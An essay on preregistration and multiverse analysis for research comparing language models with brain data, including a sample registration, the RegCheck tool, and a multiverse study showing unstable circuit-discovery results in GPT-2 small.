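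Waiting for a new model would help less in a brain study, because some chance results come from noise in the human recordings. Suppose a pooling method raises one model's score by 0.05 because it happens to suit the noise in a set of scans. If the errors in two models' scores on those scans correlate at 0.9, about 0.045 of that gain will carry over to the next model. A shuffled split would also raise both models' scores. Brain studies need a model's activations, too, so only models with downloadable weights would qualify, and the wait could be longer.

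### Comparing the answers

Testing on new human data addresses the risk that a result depends on chance features of the original recordings. Someone outside the team could hold unpublished scans, run the team's finished code on them once and publish the result. Vaccaro suggests staged registration for studies that have to adapt as they go. The team registers rules for later decisions, for example that it will use harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

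| Approach | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed recordings | Tuning the analysis to noise in the human data | New scans are expensive, and each repeated use reveals something about them |
| Future models | Tuning the analysis to one model | Luck and confounds in old recordings |
| Staged registration | Inventing a decision rule after seeing the pilot | Earlier exploration that the team doesn't disclose |
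| Registered report | Rejection because of a null result | Earlier looks at public data |

For a claim about language models and brains, sealed recordings matter most, since they also make it safe to use current models. Adding a future model is useful if the claim is about language models in general. A registered report can be combined with any of the other three, and is the only one that guarantees that a null result will be published.

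A researcher could still register many plans privately and mention only the one that succeeded. Registration sites offer partial protection against this. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a delay. However, van Miltenburg and colleagues note that this delay can last up to four years and that AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely.

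### Exploration in a young field

Søgaard, who also co-wrote the 2023 survey, and his colleagues worry that preregistration would push researchers towards safe hypotheses. They cite a study that found a multilingual model could transfer what it learned between languages, even those with different scripts. Its researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. If reviewers treated registration as a sign of quality, supervisors might steer students away from such work.

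Søgaard and colleagues also argue that negative results are harder to establish. One success is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps requires trying every reasonable version, and registration can't change this. They would require registration only for research where a false positive could do serious harm, because mistakes in NLP usually waste computing time rather than cause deaths, and other researchers can correct them quickly.

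The history of this field partly supports critics of preregistration. If Oh and Schuler had preregistered their analysis, they would probably have specified the last layer, the one they used. Kuribayashi and colleagues found the advantage of inner layers because they looked at every layer. Preregistration would not have prevented the problem with shuffled splits, because a team can register a bad split and then use it. A reviewer of a registered report might have caught the problem.

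But correction has not been especially quick. Three years passed between Schrimpf and colleagues' study and the first re-analysis by Feghhi and colleagues. The argument about negative results also applies less well to broad claims. One layer that predicts well shows that a model can predict some brain data, but a few such successes can't establish the general claim that language models process language like humans.

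Preregistration needn't restrict exploration if researchers label exploratory work as exploratory. Kuribayashi and colleagues' search produced a precise hypothesis, which Hayakawa and Saggion could then test on new texts. A sensible rule would be to expect preregistration when a team presents a result as a test of human-likeness, but not for searches like Kuribayashi and colleagues'. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) similarly asks for more evidence as claims become more ambitious. Researchers who use a model to label text need to show that the labels are accurate, while those who claim that a model works as the mind does also need to intervene on the model's internal processes.

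### A sample registration

The plan below tests one version of the claim about intermediate layers. It assumes that another laboratory has unpublished fMRI recordings of 20 people listening to 20 stories.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | In language models, the layer halfway through predicts activity in language areas better than the final layer does. |
| Earlier work | On public recordings, the team tried every layer of two models with two pooling methods. It attaches all the scores. |
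| Models | Three current models, named by exact version, and the first model with 5–15 billion parameters and downloadable weights that any of four named developers releases after registration. |
| Layer rule | The layer nearest 50% of the model's depth, and the final layer. The team will not substitute another layer. |
| Pooling | The average over all tokens spoken during each two-second scan. |
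| Measure | The correlation between predicted and real responses from a ridge regression, averaged over voxels, without dividing by a noise ceiling. |
| Split | Fit on eight named stories and test on the other twelve. Choose the regression penalty within the first eight. |
| Controls | Word rate, word frequency, position in the story and GloVe vectors, included in the regression for both layers. |
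| Exclusions | Any participant who moves more than 2 mm in over a tenth of the scans. |
| Main result | The middle layer's correlation minus the final layer's, averaged over the four models, with 95% intervals across stories and across participants. The wider interval counts. |
| Decision | Supported if the interval lies above 0 and the average is at least 0.01. Not supported if the whole interval lies below 0.01. Otherwise inconclusive. |
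| Other analyses | Scores for all layers, last-token pooling and RSA, published whatever they show and labelled exploratory. |

The layer rule matters most because, without it, the team could count a peak anywhere between the second layer and the second-to-last as a success. The decision rule also makes a null result informative, because an interval below 0.01 shows that any advantage is too small to matter by the team's own standard.

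The team should check in advance that the study can give a clear answer. If the difference between layers varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval across twelve stories will extend about 0.013 on either side of the average. The study could usually detect a true difference of 0.03 but would often be inconclusive if the true difference were 0.01, so the team might ask for more stories.

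### Recording and checking departures

Plans can change for good reasons, such as a scanner failing or a regression not running on the longest story. For each change, the team should record what it planned, what it did instead, why, and whether it had seen any results by then. If the original analysis is still possible, the team should report it beside the new one so readers can see whether the change affected the conclusion.

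*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites research from several fields showing that departures from registrations are common and that papers often don't disclose them. Reviewers seldom check registrations. In a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had consulted a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

RegCheck is a free tool that makes this comparison easier. The user supplies the registration and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusion rules. The software divides both documents into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each item. A language model then compares those passages and returns a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. It gives quotations from both documents so the user can check each verdict.

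Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. Of the eleven items compared, five match, three deviate and three lack evidence. The registration lists the change in blood sugar as the main outcome, but the paper reports the share of patients who fell below a threshold. The limit for excluding people with poor kidney function also changes from 30 to 45, which a reviewer could easily miss. Finally, the sample is 212 instead of 300 because recruitment was slow, which the paper discloses. RegCheck flags all three deviations and leaves the user to judge whether they matter.

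RegCheck involves analytic choices too. Cummins and colleagues note that a language model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt or the formatting of a document, so the tool uses fixed prompts and by default compares each item separately. They say its evaluation is still under way.

For the layer study, a user could define the layer rule, pooling and split as items to compare. If the registration specified "the layer nearest 50% of the model's depth" and the paper reported "the best intermediate layer", RegCheck should flag a deviation. If both documents described the split only as "cross-validation", it couldn't detect a switch from a contiguous split to a shuffled one. If the team had tried 20 other specifications and mentioned them in neither document, RegCheck couldn't detect those either.

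## Multiverse analysis: a preregistered test on circuit discovery

A preregistration usually commits a team to one specification, so it doesn't show whether an equally defensible one would have given a different answer. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every sensible combination and report all the results.

### Declaring the options and running them all

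*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with a study of 275 women in which the link between fertility and religiosity seemed to depend on whether a woman was single (p = .012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could, which gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 that were inconsistent and ran the other 120, of which only 7 gave a significant result. In a follow-up study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result.

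Sorting the results by analytic choice shows where the disagreement comes from. In the follow-up, much of it came from one answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the choice of how to classify these women and cut the 120 combinations in the first study to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse. They point out that preregistration can't deflate it, because an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when researchers make it in advance.

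Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a graph and a joint test. The graph shows the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath showing the analytic choices behind each one. They applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, using 1,728 specifications. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37.

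Those counts are hard to interpret alone, because every specification uses the same hurricanes. If chance raises one estimate, it tends to raise the others too. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500, at least as many specifications were significant as in the real data (37), so the joint p-value was .85. Nearly all the real estimates had the same sign, but that was not unusual in shuffled data either (p = .156). The same test found much stronger support for a study of job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names got significantly fewer calls from employers in 85 of 90 specifications, and shuffled data almost never matched this (p < .002).

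### Seven choices in circuit discovery

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuit discovery, a method of looking for the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. The study tests claims about how models work rather than whether they resemble people, but anyone who says that a model and a brain follow the same steps needs a reliable account of the model's steps.

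Earlier work had given reasons to doubt that such accounts are reliable. Mahale cites Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who found that scores for how well a circuit explains a behaviour depend on seemingly minor details of the method. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several different explanations of the same behaviour can meet the field's criteria.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, calls this the most replicated task in circuit discovery. A circuit here is a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's components. Discovery methods estimate how much the output would change if the signal on each connection were replaced, for example with the signal from an altered sentence. They then keep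 the connections with the largest estimated effects.

Mahale took every option from published software, fixed the decision rules before the main run, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes. The last column below shows how often two specifications disagreed when they used the same option for a given choice. When no choice was held fixed, they disagreed 73.2% of the time.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement with this choice fixed |
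|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric (how to judge a circuit) | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method (what replaces a signal) | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective (what the search measures) | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold (how much of the ranking to keep) | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption (how to alter the sentences) | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed (which prompts to sample) | 5 | 73.1% |

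Only five of the seven ablation methods use altered sentences, so ablation and corruption together have 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations instead of 28. Multiplying by the other options gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time because of a software error, which left 15,840.

### How often two specifications disagree

A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim with two parts. The first says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and the second whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it includes. This makes nine possible claims. The disagreement rate is the chance that two specifications, drawn at random, lead to different claims:

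F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose that ten specifications lead to three claims: five point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. There are 45 possible pairs. Ten pairs agree on early layers, three on late layers and one on middle layers, so 31 pairs disagree and F is 31/45, or 69%. The formula gives the same answer:

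1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (10×9) = 0.69

With nine equally common claims and thousands of specifications, F would be about 89%. Mahale's 73.2% is therefore high, but below the maximum.

The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications that produced a claim, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that companies file such claims as evidence under the European Union's AI Act only if a large majority of specifications agree. Even the loosest standard in the plan required 80% agreement.

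### Where the missing specifications went

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the size threshold, which depends on the evaluation metric. This happened in only 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness (how much worse the model does without the circuit), but in 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone) and in 63% and 68% of those that used the other two metrics.

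Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. The fixed-metric result counts only pairs that share a metric, and by the published counts, 77% of those pairs used comprehensiveness. Its share is larger there because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of specifications. The 59.4% thus mostly reflects disagreement among analysts who use comprehensiveness, and agreeing on sufficiency instead might have a quite different effect.

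Leaving out the failures is itself an analytic choice. If "no circuit found" counted as an outcome, it would be the most common, at 52%, and "early layers, distributed" would fall to 20%. Mahale disclosed the uneven distribution of failures before registering the plan and reports it in full.

### Circuit size and the contradiction between layers

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two most common claims comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, and the published counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These circuits make up 87% of the specifications behind that claim. The claim about late layers describes circuits with few components. Both claims could be true if the few most important connections are late in the model and most of the others are earlier.

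Mahale tested this by removing size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and comparing only circuits with the same number of connections. Disagreement fell to 27.1%. Fixing size reduced disagreement far more than fixing any of the seven choices, although size was an outcome of the analysis rather than a choice. Mahale warns that other multiverse analyses could have the same problem when their specifications select objects of different sizes.

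With the full claim and size fixed, disagreement was 27.5% overall, but it was zero for the two largest sizes and between 34% and 58% for the eight smaller ones. Without the two largest sizes, the overall figure rises to 45%, as calculated from the published results. Circuits with 10,000 connections include almost a third of the model, so their agreement is weak evidence of which part is responsible.

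The smallest circuits are also doubtful because they got only about 51% of the sentences right, about what guessing between the two names would achieve. A third of the specifications selected circuits this small, with just 10 connections, and an analyst could reasonably refuse to call such a circuit an explanation. In the middle of the range, from 500 to 2,000 connections, disagreement was between 43% and 57%. The instability therefore doesn't depend only on the extremes, though this middle range contains just 928 specifications.

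Size also affects the finding that the circuits barely overlap. In a typical pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. By this measure, a circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1%. Based on the published counts, 47% of the pairs differed so much in size that their overlap could not have exceeded 4%. The typical overlap would therefore have been low even if the smaller circuit in every pair had been part of the larger one.

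### Why the comparison with random circuits reversed

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. The random circuits disagreed less often than the discovered ones when all sizes were pooled (67.7% against 73.2%), but more often when size was held fixed (42.3% against 27.5%).

A random circuit with at least 1,000 connections involves every component of the model, so it always leads to the same claim. This made random circuits look stable in the pooled comparison, although they contain no information about the task. Among circuits with 10 connections, random ones led to different claims 73% of the time, compared with 45% for discovered ones. Discovery methods therefore find something real, since they tend to select the same parts of the model, but their results still vary too much to establish which layers are responsible.

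Among pairs of equal size, discovered circuits disagreed less often at the five sizes up to 200 connections, but more often at 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest circuits make up about half of these pairs and largely determine the average.

Circuits with different structures might still do the same computation. Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), who found such cases when they varied the inputs. If that were true here, two circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. They agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what their accuracy alone would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015), and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, though it is weaker for the most accurate ones. They get about 95% of sentences right, so kappa mostly reflects whether they share their few errors.

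The results come from one model and one task. When the study appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

### When the options are not equally good

Del Giudice and Gangestad object that a multiverse treats its options as interchangeable even when some are better. Five choices with two options each give 32 specifications, and if one option is better in each choice, only one specification uses the better option every time.

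*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) demonstrates the danger of including poorly justified specifications, using simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20. Del Giudice and Gangestad combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. Across the 1,216 specifications, the median effect was 0.01, and 27% were significant, some in the wrong direction. Many specifications used poor measures. Others controlled for fatigue, which in the simulation is caused by both inflammation and depression, so controlling for it distorts the link between them. When Del Giudice and Gangestad assessed each option on its merits, they excluded about 99% of the specifications.

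They would put options in the same multiverse only if they had good reason to expect equivalent answers, leave out options known to be worse, and run separate exploratory analyses when they couldn't tell. By this standard, Mahale's random seeds belong together, but the evaluation metrics probably don't. Some metrics test whether the model needs a circuit and others test whether the circuit is enough by itself, so different answers could both be right. Mahale would presumably reply that two companies could file either answer as "how the system works", and that analysts who share a metric still disagree 59.4% of the time.

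Social scientists had a similar argument in 2025. Katrin Auspurg argued that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions, according to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that scholars disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set in advance can assume away the uncertainty. They added that over 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set were not significant. This second point is weaker, because estimates can all agree and still be too imprecise to reach significance.

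Steegen and colleagues accept that the list of options is subjective, but argue that presenting a single combination is more misleading. Showing the results for each choice also helps readers who disagree with the list. Del Giudice and Gangestad concede that most researchers would notice from their simulation's specification curve that the sign of the effect depended on whether fatigue was controlled for. The true effect was hard to see in the median, but a reader who knew not to control for fatigue could have looked at the relevant part of the graph.

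Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, warns against reading the share of specifications that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true. Adding near-copies of a favoured option would raise its share without adding evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications partly for this reason, and their shuffling test accounts for any remaining overlap. Mahale calculates no p-value across specifications and states that the confidence intervals (72.5% to 73.8% for the main result) apply only to the declared grid.

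A team could also choose its grid to get the spread it wants. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used AI agents to build multiverses for 324 finance papers, shows one way to make this harder. The agents that prepared the data could not test the effect of interest, and an agent fixed the grid before any agent estimated an alternative. Hullman notes that AI agents have made multiverses easy to run, so deciding what belongs in one is now the harder part.

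### A specification curve on brain data

*How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?* (Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava, 2025) applied a multiverse analysis to comparisons between models and brains, though the participants looked at pictures rather than reading or listening. It re-examined a comparison of vision models, language models and models trained on both images and text. Its 52 specifications varied how to normalise the fMRI signal, how to model its delay and which voxels to include.

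In the parahippocampal area, which is involved in recognising scenes, the direction of the result depended on the specification. In one group of 13 specifications, models trained on images and text matched the brain significantly better than vision models did. In another group of 13, vision models matched it better, significantly so in 10. In the fusiform area, the original study found that language models did significantly worse than the other two types, but this result did not hold across the 52 specifications.

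Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested whether 335 alternative ways of processing one person's fMRI data gave a pattern of distances between stimuli similar to the original. They report significant similarity for 126 of them, compared with all 250 specifications for EEG. These counts need caution because the team used only 19 shuffles for fMRI and 10 for EEG. If the real data count as one of the possible arrangements, as they should, the lowest possible p-values are 0.05 for fMRI and 0.09 for EEG, both above the team's cut-off of 0.025.

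For language, *How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) re-analysed six fMRI datasets, but it mainly tested whether results hold across datasets rather than across specifications. There doesn't seem to be a published multiverse analysis of reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues came closest, with 15,833 scores across datasets, models and layers, but they kept the regression and its control variables largely the same.

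### A small multiverse for brain alignment

Suppose a team wants to test whether a language model's activations predict activity in language areas beyond what simpler features do. It has fMRI recordings of people listening to 16 stories. For each specification, it fits one regression with word rate, position in the story and fixed word vectors, and another that adds the model's activations. The result is the gain in correlation on stories not used to fit either regression.

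| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Halfway through the model; three-quarters through; the best layer on the fitting stories |
| Pooling within each scan | Average over tokens; last token |
| Delay in the fMRI signal | Standard response curve; separate weights for four delays |
| Language areas | A separate scan for each person; a published atlas |

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. Researchers can run them all with software such as the library described in *LITcoder* (2025), which lets them swap the methods for downsampling, signal delay and regression.

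The team leaves out shuffled splits because they are known to be worse. It keeps the control features fixed because changing them would change the question. It also leaves out RSA, which answers a different question and would need its own multiverse. Explained variance is nearly redundant with correlation, so including both would only double the number of analyses.

For the joint test, the team first removes from the activations whatever the control features can predict. It then runs the permutation test described earlier, pairing each story's remaining activations with the brain responses to another story. For every new pairing, it runs all 24 specifications and compares their median gain, instead of the maximum, with the median gain from the correct pairing.

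Before looking at any results, the team declares that three conditions must hold for the data to support the claim:

- The median gain is at least 0.01.
- The joint p-value is below 0.05.
- The median gain is above zero for every option in the table, taken separately.

The last condition matters if the results depend on one choice. Suppose the 12 specifications that average over tokens have gains between 0.02 and 0.04, and the 12 that keep the last token have gains between −0.01 and 0. The overall median could then be 0.01, and the joint test could easily be significant, but the claim would fail for last-token pooling. The team should then report that the gain depends on averaging and find out why before making a general claim.

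If all three conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on any of the four choices, but it could still depend on something that all 24 specifications share. For example, if the team had used shuffled splits in every specification, features that encode only closeness in time could also have passed.
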